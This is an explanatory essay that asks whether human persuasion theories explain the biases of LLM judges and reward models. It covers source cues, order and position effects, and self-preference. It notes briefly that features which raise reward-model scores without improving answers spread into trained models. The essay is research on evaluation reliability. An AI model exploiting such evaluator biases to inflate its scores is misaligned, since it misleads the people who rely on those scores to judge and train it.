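# Whether theories of human persuasion apply to machine evaluators

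## What theories of persuasion say about people, and what a machine evaluator is

A machine evaluator is a computer model that outputs a judgement of a text. Companies and researchers use machine evaluators to mark answers, to decide which of two chatbot replies is better, and to supply the reward signal from which other AI systems learn. Most today are large language models or adaptations of them. Large language models are programs that have learned from an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues, and they can also answer questions and follow instructions. A machine evaluator's scores depend on the content of a text, but also on things that have little bearing on its merit, such as an expert's endorsement, length or a compliment.

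The things that sway machine evaluators' judgements also sway people's. Social psychologists have studied attitudes since the 1920s, and since about 1980 they have had two well-developed theories of when people weigh the reasons in a message and when they rely on something simpler. Researchers who test machine evaluators have borrowed much of the vocabulary of this work. It is hard to tell whether the theories explain the machines' behaviour or only supply terms for it unless we know what the machines are, and what psychologists have claimed and shown about people.

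### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score a text or choose between texts. For example, a researcher might give the model a news article and two summaries of it, then ask which summary is more coherent. The model returns "Summary B", often with a sentence or two of explanation. She might instead show it one summary and ask for a score from 1 to 5.

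Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the practice, describe all such set-ups as one function with four inputs and three outputs:

(result, explanation, feedback) = E(type, criteria, item, references)

The item is the text being judged, and the criteria are the standards for judging it, such as fluency or factual accuracy. References are optional model answers for comparison. The type of evaluation is pointwise when the judge marks one text alone, pairwise when it compares two, and listwise when it ranks a whole set. The result is the score, choice or ranking. The explanation gives the reasons for the result, and the feedback is a set of suggestions for improving the text.

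The attraction is mostly practical. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the overlap in wording between a text and a reference, often miss coherence and creativity, and human raters are slow and expensive. But Li and colleagues also describe a weakness that bears on any comparison with human opinion. A judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4 when it marks them separately, and then fail to prefer the higher-scoring output when both appear side by side. It may place A above B and B above C without placing A above C. The wording of the prompt template can shift the results as well. A score from an LLM judge is therefore a response to a particular way of asking, and it would be rash to treat it as a readout of a settled view. (Answers to opinion surveys have some of the same trouble, though psychologists have had longer to get used to it.)

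A reward model is a narrower evaluator that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For the question "Why is the sky blue?", it might assign 1.8 to a response about the scattering of sunlight and −0.6 to one about the sky reflecting the sea. The numbers mean little alone, but they rank the scattering answer higher. Developers fit a reward model to a large set of human choices between responses, so that the response people picked tends to get the higher number. It usually receives no list of criteria and gives no explanation, though some recent designs produce written reasoning before the score.

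Reward models are mainly used to train language models. A developer adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores, and any feature that raises the score without improving the response tends to become more common in that model's writing.

A typical LLM judge has been through three stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example instructions and answers so that it responds to requests. Preference training adjusts the model further using choices that people or other models have made between responses, often through a reward model. The reward model usually starts as a language model that has been through pretraining and perhaps instruction tuning, and developers replace the part that outputs words with one that outputs a number.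 A machine evaluator could therefore have picked up human habits of judgement from the human writing used in pretraining, the human preferences used later, or both.

### Two theories of when people think

By the late 1970s, social psychologists had many findings on persuasion but little agreement on how they fit together. An expert source would make a message more convincing in one experiment and make no difference in the next. The theories that appeared around 1980 offered an explanation, which was that the same feature of a message should have different effects depending on whether people are thinking about the message.

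In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, elaboration is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message that bear on the issue. When elaboration is high, persuasion takes the central route. The person examines the arguments and forms an attitude based on their own thoughts for or against them. When elaboration is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route, and the attitude follows from a cue, which is a feature of the message or its source that can sway judgement without being part of the argument. Cues can include a speaker's expertise or good looks, pleasant music, and the mere number of arguments.

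A person needs both motivation and ability to take the central route. Personal relevance raises motivation, and people also differ in their need for cognition, which is how much they habitually enjoy effortful thinking. Distraction, fatigue and material that is too hard to follow reduce ability, while background knowledge, time and repetition increase it. Petty and Cacioppo also claim that attitudes formed by thinking last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour more reliably than attitudes formed from cues.

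They also hold that one variable can play several roles. Simply Psychology's encyclopedia entry *Elaboration Likelihood Model* illustrates this with a study of pen advertisements, in which a good mood made participants like the pen more whether they were thinking little or thinking hard. Participants who were thinking little liked it more because they felt good. When participants were thinking hard, the mood raised their liking by encouraging more favourable thoughts about the pen's features.

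Chaiken (1980) introduced the heuristic-systematic model, which makes a similar distinction. Systematic processing means scrutinising the arguments with effort, and it corresponds closely to the central route. Heuristic processing means judging a message by simple cues and learned rules of thumb, such as "experts are right" or "a long message is a strong message". A person who has a rule that fits the message can form an opinion without examining the arguments.

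The two theories differ in how they explain the power of a cue. For Chaiken, a cue works because the person has a rule that connects it with being right. Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route covers more varied processes, including simple association. For example, a position can gain appeal because people heard it while eating something they liked, even if they have no rule connecting food with truth. Chaiken also proposes that people stop processing a message once they are as confident in their judgement as they want to be.

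The theories also differ over whether a person can weigh arguments and rely on cues at the same time. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues lose influence as elaboration rises. In the heuristic-systematic model, the two modes can run together, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in a later account of the theory, describe three ways they may combine. If a careful reader meets an argument from a recognised expert, the effects may add up, so that the reader is moved both by the argument and by the rule that experts are right. One mode may weaken the other, as when the argument is so plainly good or bad that the rule contributes nothing. The modes may also interact, as when the expert's name affects how the reader interprets the argument. In practice the theories overlap so much that experimenters have trouble telling them apart.

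The two models' similarities matter more here than their differences. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject both models but summarize their shared claim fairly. People's attitudes change by the central route or systematic mode when conditions encourage them to work through the arguments, and by the peripheral route or heuristic mode when conditions restrict that effort.

That core can be put as two inequalities. Let C be the difference that a cue makes to agreement, for example agreement when the source is an expert minus agreement when the source is not. Let Q be the difference that argument quality makes: agreement with a strong version of the message minus agreement with a weak one. Both theories predict

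C(low) > C(high)

Q(high) > Q(low)

where "low" and "high" refer to how motivated and able people are to think. Statisticians call a pattern of this kind an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Almost any theory of persuasion, and a fair amount of common sense, allows for the fact that experts persuade. Petty, Cacioppo and Chaiken went further: expertise should persuade less, and good reasons more, once people have cause and opportunity to think. An experiment that finds only that C is above zero does not test that claim.

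### Four experiments

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran their experiment three decades before either theory. Students in an advanced history course at Yale filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how much they trusted a long list of authors and publications. Five days later a guest lecturer gave them a booklet of four short articles on topical questions: whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for the steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas.

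For each version of an article, Hovland and Weiss varied only the name at the end. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy.

Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings of an article. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which it moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for credible sources and 6.6% for the others, but the results varied widely by topic. On submarines, the figures were 36.0% and zero. On the future of cinemas, the figure was slightly higher for a gossip columnist than for *Fortune* magazine, at 16.7% against 12.9%.

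The students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers out of four. Credibility affected whether they accepted the material but not whether they learned it. Hovland and Weiss described the reaction to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it."

They also asked the students to judge the articles, which is closer to a machine evaluator's task than changing an opinion is. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was credible, compared with 51.2% when it was not. Among those who had disagreed or had no view, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. The articles were identical, so the students' judgments of the text depended on their trust in the source as well as their prior opinions.

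Four weeks later the difference in opinion change had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% from the starting point. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it, so distrust of the writer no longer keeps them from accepting it. They called the delayed gain the sleeper effect, a term from earlier wartime research on army films.

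Hovland and Weiss acknowledge that their experiment had no neutral condition, so it leaves open whether trusted names raised agreement or distrusted names lowered it. They also did not vary how good the arguments were or how hard the students had to think. They established that C is above zero for these students and topics, but could not find out when it grows or shrinks.

Research on distraction introduced the ability to think as a factor in persuasion. Earlier researchers had noticed that a distracted audience is sometimes easier to persuade, which is surprising if persuasion depends on attention. Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock proposed in 1976 that whether distraction helps or hurts persuasion depends on what the audience would otherwise have been thinking. They had students listen to a message that was either easy or hard to argue against while recording the positions of Xs that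 flashed on a screen, and they varied how often the Xs appeared.

Distraction made the weak messages more persuasive and the strong messages less so. In the notation above, Q shrinks. Simply Psychology attributes this to thought disruption. People normally raise silent objections to a weak message and have favourable thoughts about a strong one, and a second task interferes with both. The title of the 1976 paper mentions a competing explanation, effort justification, in which people value a message more because they had to strain to follow it. That would explain why weak messages became more persuasive, but not why strong ones became less so. Later experiments found that distracted people rely more on whatever feelings they have while listening, and that extra time to think about the message restores their sensitivity to argument strength.

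Testing how thinking and cues interact required a design that varied both, and Chaiken had come close to one. In her first experiment, readers highly involved in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Readers with low involvement changed their opinions more when the communicator was likable, and the number of arguments made no difference. In a second experiment, involved readers were slightly more persuaded by five arguments from an unlikable communicator than by one from a likable communicator, while uninvolved readers were clearly more persuaded by the single argument from the likable one.

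Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, noted that the number of arguments can itself be a cue. A person who has understood nothing of a message can still notice that it contains many points and agree with it for that reason. An effect of number therefore does not show that people weighed the arguments, so the study held the number and length of the arguments constant and varied their quality.

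The participants were 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. They heard a recording, supposedly to rate its broadcast quality, which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

- Involvement. Half the students learned that changes might come in the following year, and so would affect them. The other half learned that changes might come in ten years.
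- Source. The report behind the recording came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, with a Princeton professor in the chair, or from a class at a local high school. The voice was the same.
- Argument quality. Both versions developed eight arguments and were equally long. The strong version relied on statistics and data, such as a reversal of falling test scores at universities that had brought in the examination. The weak version relied more on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an examination and now had a prestigious academic post.

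Petty and colleagues pretested a pool of arguments and called an argument strong if it produced mainly favourable thoughts, and weak if it produced mainly counterarguments. Researchers in the field usually define argument quality this way. "Strong" and "weak" therefore describe how people respond when they think about an argument, which may or may not match what a logician would approve.

The students then gave their own view of the examination on two scales, which the experimenters standardised and averaged. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message scored −0.18.

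| Involvement | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source | Difference made by expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| High | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| Low | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| Low | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

Averaged over argument quality, source expertise raised agreement by about 0.7 when the examination was ten years off (low involvement) and by about 0.1 when it was imminent (high involvement). Averaged over sources, strong arguments raised agreement more than weak ones did, by about 0.3 at low involvement and about 1.1 at high involvement. Both inequalities hold. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an imminent examination agreed with the proposal significantly more than the students who had heard nothing.

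Petty and colleagues also asked the students to list the arguments they remembered. Involvement did not affect how many they remembered, and among students who had heard the same message, those who remembered more arguments were no more likely to agree. Apparently, therefore, involvement changed how the students evaluated the arguments.

The result is neat, but the evidence for it is modest. Each of the eight conditions had about 18 students, and the interaction between involvement and expertise only just reached the usual threshold of significance (p < .05, compared with p < .02 for involvement and argument quality). The check on the source manipulation also complicates the result. Students rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 out of 11 when he was associated with the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 when he was associated with the high-school class. They rated them at 7.6 when the arguments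 were strong and 4.9 when the arguments were weak, so the arguments affected how qualified he seemed more than the label did. Listeners may therefore infer source quality from argument quality, or the reverse, even when an experimenter varies the two independently.

Cues generally have less influence the more people think, but *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) showed a condition under which this does not happen. Participants read a description of a telephone answering machine, which came either from *Consumer Reports*, an independent product-testing magazine, or from a shop's promotional material. The description was clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous, and the task was important for some participants but not for others.

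Chaiken and Maheswaran found that when the task was unimportant, the credibility of the source alone determined participants' attitudes, whatever the quality or clarity of the description. When the task was important and the description was clearly favourable or clearly unfavourable, systematic processing alone determined attitudes. Both results repeat those of 1981. But when the task was important and the description was ambiguous, credibility mattered again. Although participants were examining the evidence carefully, a credible source led them to think more favourably about the product, and this accounted for part of credibility's effect on their attitudes.

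This limits what a single cue effect can show. If a source's expertise still sways readers who have every reason to think carefully, they may be taking a shortcut, or they may be thinking hard about an ambiguous message. Distinguishing the two requires a message of known clarity and some evidence of how readers processed it. In experiments on people, that evidence is usually the thoughts participants write down after the message.

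### How well the theories hold for people

Kruglanski and Thompson make the most thorough theoretical objection to the dual-process theories. They grant that these theories explained why a variable such as expertise has different effects in different circumstances, but deny that the explanation requires two processes. In their alternative, the unimodel, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion through if-then beliefs. "If an expert recommends it, it is good; an expert recommends it; so it is good" has the same form as an inference from test scores. Evidence varies in how hard it is to process and how relevant it is to the question.

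Their case rests on a confound in the classic experiments, where the arguments were usually long and complex and the cues short and simple. An expert's title takes a second to read, while eight developed arguments take several minutes. People with little motivation will therefore use the title, perhaps because it is easy to process rather than because it is a cue. According to Simply Psychology's account of this work, when the information about the source is instead long and takes effort to evaluate, such as an expert's résumé of several pages, it sways only people who are thinking hard, as arguments are supposed to. When experimenters make cues and arguments equally relevant, the difference between the two routes tends to disappear.

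Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model answer that it never tied any kind of information to one route. A tired patient may use a doctor's title as a shortcut, but the same patient may scrutinise the doctor's credentials as evidence before major surgery. This is what Petty and Cacioppo mean by multiple roles. The answer is fair, but if a variable can serve as a cue, as an argument or as a bias on thinking, a researcher can fit nearly any result to the theory afterwards by choosing the role. The problem is worse when nobody measures elaboration separately. Experimenters often take an effect of argument quality as the sign that people were thinking, and then use the thinking to explain the same effect.

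Both sides nevertheless expect much the same result in the standard experiment. When the cues are short and the arguments are long, Kruglanski and Thompson also predict that unmotivated people will rely on the cue. So the interaction could be real without two processes producing it.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give this effect qualified support. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, found that it depends on the type of involvement. Where people had a practical stake in the outcome, as with the examination in Missouri, greater involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and, less consistently, made weak arguments less so. Where the issue touched on people's values, greater involvement mostly made them harder to persuade. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University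 dissertation, says that tests of whether a practical stake produces even-handed thinking have given "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that such a stake does so only in people who know little about the topic beforehand, and two experiments gave this some support. A later meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter (2015) pooled 134 effects and, according to Simply Psychology, broadly confirmed the central prediction of the elaboration likelihood model.

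If failed experiments were less likely to be published, a meta-analysis will overestimate the effect. Replication with a fixed plan and a large sample avoids that problem. For Many Labs 3, published in 2016, Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a set of well-known psychological experiments at multiple universities with the same materials. In one of the original experiments, from 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris had found that argument quality makes more difference to people high in need for cognition than to people low in it. This is the second inequality, with a personality trait in place of the examination date. Many Labs 3 did not find the interaction.

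Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu replied in 2017 with a new experiment. They argued that the replication had departed from the original in ways that mattered, such as using shorter messages, and did not account for later research on when the effect appears. In their experiment, the interaction again failed to appear under conditions modelled on Many Labs 3, but it did appear under conditions closer to the original.

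Luttrell and his co-authors tested their explanation in a way that could have counted against it. This matters because a failed replication always differs from the original in some way, so a reply of this kind can look like special pleading. Ebersole and colleagues then repeated the test at several sites. With the improved procedure they found the interaction, though much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had reported. They did not find reliable evidence that the improved procedure worked better than the one in Many Labs 3, which was the point in dispute. Researchers outside the group that discovered the interaction have therefore found it too, but at a size that an experiment with 18 participants in each condition would usually miss.

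## What it would take for a human theory to apply to a machine

A researcher could repeat the Missouri experiment on an LLM judge. She would give the judge the argument for a comprehensive examination twice, attributing it once to the Carnegie Commission and once to a high-school class, and ask each time how convincing it is. A higher score for the Carnegie version would resemble the human result, but how much she could conclude from that would depend on how close the resemblance is.

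### Three kinds of match

An effect match exists when a cue moves people and models in the same direction. Evidence for one is easy to collect. Researchers give a model judge two versions of a text that differ only in the cue, then check whether its score changes in the same direction as people's agreement. When the cue is an answer's position in the prompt, they show the judge the same pair of answers in both orders and check whether its choice stays the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) applies this method to judges with and without a reasoning mode.

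A condition match exists when the cue's effect also grows and shrinks under the same conditions in people and machines. The inequality C(low) > C(high) describes this pattern, and testing it in a machine requires counterparts to "low" and "high". For people, "low" was an examination ten years away and "high" was one a year away. An LLM judge won't take the examination, so the researcher must choose something else, which could be a prompt that calls the decision important, an instruction to reason first, or a larger model. These may give different answers, so she should choose before seeing the results. She also needs evidence that the manipulation worked, separate from the effect she hopes to explain.

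A process match exists when the same kind of processing produces the effect in both humans and the model. Scores alone rarely establish this, because different processes can yield the same scores. One way to establish a match is to use a human theory precise enough to make further predictions. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with human memory, examining whether a model reproduces a human pattern "in a form an existing memory model would recognize". Another way is to intervene inside the model, because if changing a component changes the effect, that component is part of the process. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) describes changing which tokens a network's early layers could draw on, then observing how the later layers responded.

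How closely a machine's process must resemble the human one depends on the theory. Chaiken's heuristic processing needs only a learned rule and a judgement based on it, and neither requires neurons.

### The argument from a shared shift

The case for applying a persuasion theory to machines often takes the following form, though writers seldom set it out:

1. A cue shifts the judgements of machine evaluators in the same direction as it shifts people's.
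2. The best explanation of a shared shift is a shared process.
3. The theory correctly describes that process in people.
4. Therefore the theory applies to machine evaluators.

Experiments can settle the first premise one cue at a time. The third is less secure than its place in textbooks suggests, since Kruglanski and Thompson accept most of the classic results but reject the claim that two processes produce them. But the argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is an inference to the best explanation and is therefore weak if other explanations fit equally well. A cue can only raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so a model could easily match the human direction by chance. A model that has learned from human writing and human choices might also reproduce the direction through a different process.

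Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher starts out 20% confident that judges and people share a process, and that a shared process would certainly produce an effect match. If training on human material would produce the match nine times in ten without a shared process, seeing it should raise her confidence only to about 22%. If training would produce it one time in ten, her confidence should rise to about 71%. Condition matches are usually better evidence because fewer rival accounts predict them. But a model that imitates human writing could also imitate the circumstances in which people defer to experts, so a condition match could also appear without a shared process.

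### Order effects in people

The order in which information arrives affects both people and language models, and the effects can look very similar. People who study a list remember the first items (primacy) and the last items (recency) better than those in between. Language models often make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". If similar effects in people and models were good evidence that the same process causes both, they should be good evidence in this case.

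The best-known theory of order effects in judgement is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in full in 1992. In the model, a person starts from a current belief, called the anchor, and adjusts it as each piece of evidence arrives. In one version, the belief S lies between 0 and 1. Supporting evidence of strength p raises it by p(1 − S), and opposing evidence of strength n lowers it by nS, so the same opposing evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

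If the starting belief is 0.5 and p and n are both 0.4, supporting evidence presented first raises the belief to 0.70, and opposing evidence then lowers it to 0.42. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. The later evidence has more influence, and the gap between the two final beliefs is always p × n. The model therefore implies more recency when the evidence conflicts more sharply. It implies none when all the evidence points the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports the predicted increase in recency when conflicting evidence was further apart in value.

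Hogarth and Einhorn also expected the effect to depend on how people respond. When a task is short and simple, they expected primacy if people judge once at the end and recency if they judge again after each item. In complex tasks they expected recency either way, because people who cannot hold all the evidence in mind revise their opinion one item at a time instead.

Qiao and Lagnado tested this with a criminal case in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025). Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence, in one order or the other. Participants who gave a judgement after every piece put the final probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Those who judged each set as a whole showed no reliable order effect, contrary to Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks. Qiao and Lagnado suggest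 that these participants may have built a single coherent story, in which case the order of the evidence should matter little.

A condition match for this experiment would therefore require a judge to favour later evidence when it updates its verdict after every item, and to show little or no order effect when it reads the whole set first. Having a judge choose between two essays is quite a different test, because the essays are rival options, whereas the jurors' evidence all bore on one question. Researchers use "primacy" and "recency" for order effects in both kinds of test.

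### Position bias in language models

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token information from other tokens. Two parts of this design depend on a token's position. The causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. The position encoding supplies information about order or distance, and the most popular kind, rotary position encoding, tends to favour nearby tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that the other operations give the same result regardless of a token's position, so position bias must come from these two.

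An example with three tokens shows how the mask favours the beginning. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three tokens, and the second token's content comes equally from the first token and itself. The second layer averages these mixtures, so the third token's content is then 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself.

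Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with only masked attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. They also trained small networks on data in which the answer was equally likely to appear in any position. These networks still favoured early positions, and the deeper ones did so more strongly. Position encodings shifted some of the weight back towards recent tokens.

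Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's representation forward alongside the attention step and give the last token a direct path to the output. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) showed that the mask and these connections together produce a U-shaped curve of influence before any training. In a 24-layer network with random weights, the first and last positions in a 2,048-token input influenced the output far more than the middle did. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. Because the network had not been trained on any text, it could not have acquired this curve by imitating people.

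Chowdhury adds that influence measured this way is not the same as accuracy, and that training may work around it. The beginning of a text also does not always have the most influence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that in short passages the recency effect grew from layer to layer while the primacy effect stayed weak. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) treats the mask, the residual connections and the position encoding as competing sources of bias. Its combined account tracked the measured influence of tokens across 30 model-dataset pairs, with about 85% less error than an account based on attention alone.

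The most direct evidence comes from removing the order bias. Wang and colleagues changed the models' attention so that each candidate answer could draw on the others, and assigned positions by relevance instead of by place in the prompt. They prove that the output then cannot depend on the order of the candidates. The method requires no retraining, and it raised the models' accuracy in comparing pieces of reasoning by 8 to 10 percentage points.

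The mask's effect differs from anchoring in the belief-adjustment model, though a defender of the second premise might equate the two because early text in a transformer influences everything after it. In that model, the order effect depends on what the evidence says and disappears when all the evidence agrees. The mask has its effect whatever the text says. In the short-passage study, the positional profiles of different texts were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) also reports a similar curve in a model without attention, which reads text by updating a running internal state. Similar order effects are therefore poor evidence that the underlying processes are the same.

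Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide some evidence about when a human theory might apply, though their models chose between investments and did not judge texts. They showed seven models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, regardless of which portfolio was there. Models never did this in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. They did it in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally attractive.

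Position therefore acted as a tie-breaker, whereas conflicting evidence moves people most when the pieces of evidence are far apart. This contrast is not enough to establish a condition mismatch, because the distance between two pieces of evidence on one question differs from the distance between two options. Also, any modest advantage for one position, whatever its source, will mostly change the outcome when the options are close.

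### Whether reasoning removes position bias

If position is a cue like any other, the dual-process theories suggest that more thinking should weaken its effect. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and the results did not consistently fit this prediction. Their measure of position bias is the log-odds that position alone adds to the first option, with zero meaning no bias. The last two columns below show this bias as the share of choices that would go to the first option if the two options were exactly tied.

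| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning | First option at a tie, without | First option at a tie, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.172 | 2.628 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.384 | 1.520 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.717 | 2.134 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.305 | −1.141 | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning generally made the models more decisive, but this does not explain the increase in position bias, which was proportionally larger than the increase in sensitivity to the portfolios' merits. In Llama, sensitivity rose about fivefold and position bias about fifteenfold. In Gemma, sensitivity hardly changed and position bias tripled.

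Qwen's reversal is less convincing. Even without reasoning, its bias was 0.305 on one selection of portfolio pairs and averaged −0.987 on random selections, so the sign depended on which pairs the model saw. The other three models had similar biases on both kinds of selection.

The results were different on exam questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap in six of eight models, from 12.1 to 2.7 points in the largest Qwen 3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which was also used in the investment study, the gap fell from 6.6 to 5.0. The prompt made no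 difference in GPT-5.2 and widened the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 to 3.4. Li, Li and colleagues describe models trained to reason at length as "nearly immune". The prompt helped less reliably in languages other than English. With it, one mid-sized model had a gap of 3.4 points in English and 27.5 in Japanese.

The two studies use different measures and mostly different models, so any reconciliation is tentative. Reasoning may help when there is a correct answer to find. A model that works out the answer to a chemistry question doesn't need to rely on the answer's position. There is no correct choice between two portfolios that trade return against risk, and Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may then rationalise a preference caused by position. This would resemble the answering-machine experiment, in which a source's credibility biased careful readers only when the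 product description was ambiguous. An experiment that varied ambiguity and reasoning in the same judges would show whether the resemblance is real.

The order of the options can still affect a model's choice, even with stronger models and long reasoning. *Tampered ML* (2026) had recent frontier models choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. The models often picked the original in one order but not in the other. When the original came second, several models also reported less confidence and produced longer reasoning. The pattern was strongest in Anthropic's Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

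### Fluency and self-preference

Psychologists call the ease of taking in a message processing fluency. People tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to read or when they have seen or heard it before. The usual explanation is that they treat the feeling of ease as a sign of truth. The effect tends to shrink when they notice an irrelevant reason for the ease, such as a clear typeface.

The obvious machine counterpart is probability. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

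perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it) )

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Familiar phrasing scores low and odd phrasing scores high.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) used perplexity to explain why judges favour their own writing. Nearly all the judges in the study rated responses with lower perplexity more highly, whether or not one of the responses was their own. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. On this account, a judge favours its own output because the text is familiar, and it can do so without identifying the author.

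Later work suggests that perplexity explains only a small part of judges' preferences between answers in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between relative perplexity and preference, which would account for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to pick an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

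*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether each judge still favoured its own responses among the quarter it found most predictable. On a ratio where 1 means no favouritism, the result was 1.48 for programming problems and 1.03 for health questions. The perplexity account roughly predicts the health result but not the programming result. When the judges were asked to identify their own outputs, self-preference on the programming problems was much stronger for the outputs they recognised, with a ratio of 1.88. Recognising one's own work is a different process from finding text easy to read, and would need a different human theory.

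Even where judges favour probable text, this may not be a fluency effect in the psychologists' sense, for two reasons. First, clear, conventional prose is often better prose, so a judge may be right to reward it, and a fair test has to hold quality constant. Second, in the human account, the person takes ease of processing as information about truth. Researchers compute perplexity from the model's predictions, and a correlation between perplexity and scores does not show that the judge uses it. Changing the model's familiarity with a phrase while keeping the meaning constant would provide better evidence. For a condition match, the preference would have to weaken once the judge had been told why the text was familiar.

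### Process and origin

People often ask whether a judge's bias is a genuine analogue of a human heuristic or an artefact of training, but this combines two questions. One is about process, or how the system gets from the text to the judgement. The other is about origin, or how evolution, learning or training gave the system that tendency. The two can vary independently. Two pupils who learned arithmetic from the same teacher may find 7 × 8 by different methods, one from memory and the other by adding 8 to 48, while pupils with different teachers may use the same method.

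Training may be the source of a machine judge's tendency, but that doesn't by itself disqualify the tendency from being a heuristic, since many human heuristics are learned too. On Chaiken's account, people rely on "experts are right" because they have learned it, presumably from experience with experts who were right.

The origin of a judge's behaviour can still be evidence about the process behind it, because some kinds of training make some processes more likely. Suppose preference training has made a judge favour answers that mention Harvard. The judge may have learned a general rule that expertise indicates correctness, or it may only respond to a few prestigious names. Training could produce either, but only the general rule would resemble Chaiken's heuristic. A researcher could tell them apart by describing an expert in unfamiliar terms, such as a technician who has repaired the same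 turbine for thirty years, and checking whether the score still rises.

Order effects show how the two questions can have different answers. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small language models from scratch on two tasks from memory research. Models that had to recall a whole list tended to start at the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items showed recency. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed the U-shaped curve. Some psychologists explain the human curve as an adaptation to what people need to remember, and Salvatore and colleagues propose the same kind of origin for both curves.

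Their experiments also show that primacy depends on a model's architecture. It appeared in another network that processes a sequence from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder reads the whole input in both directions. Disrupting the heavy attention that models give to the earliest tokens removed primacy and left performance on the last-few-items task intact. Humans and models may well face the same demands on memory but meet them in different ways. The position effects in models probably come from both architecture and training data, since Chowdhury found the U-shaped influence before training, and Wu and colleagues found "lost in the middle" only when their training data favoured both ends of the sequence.

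### Using experiments designed for people

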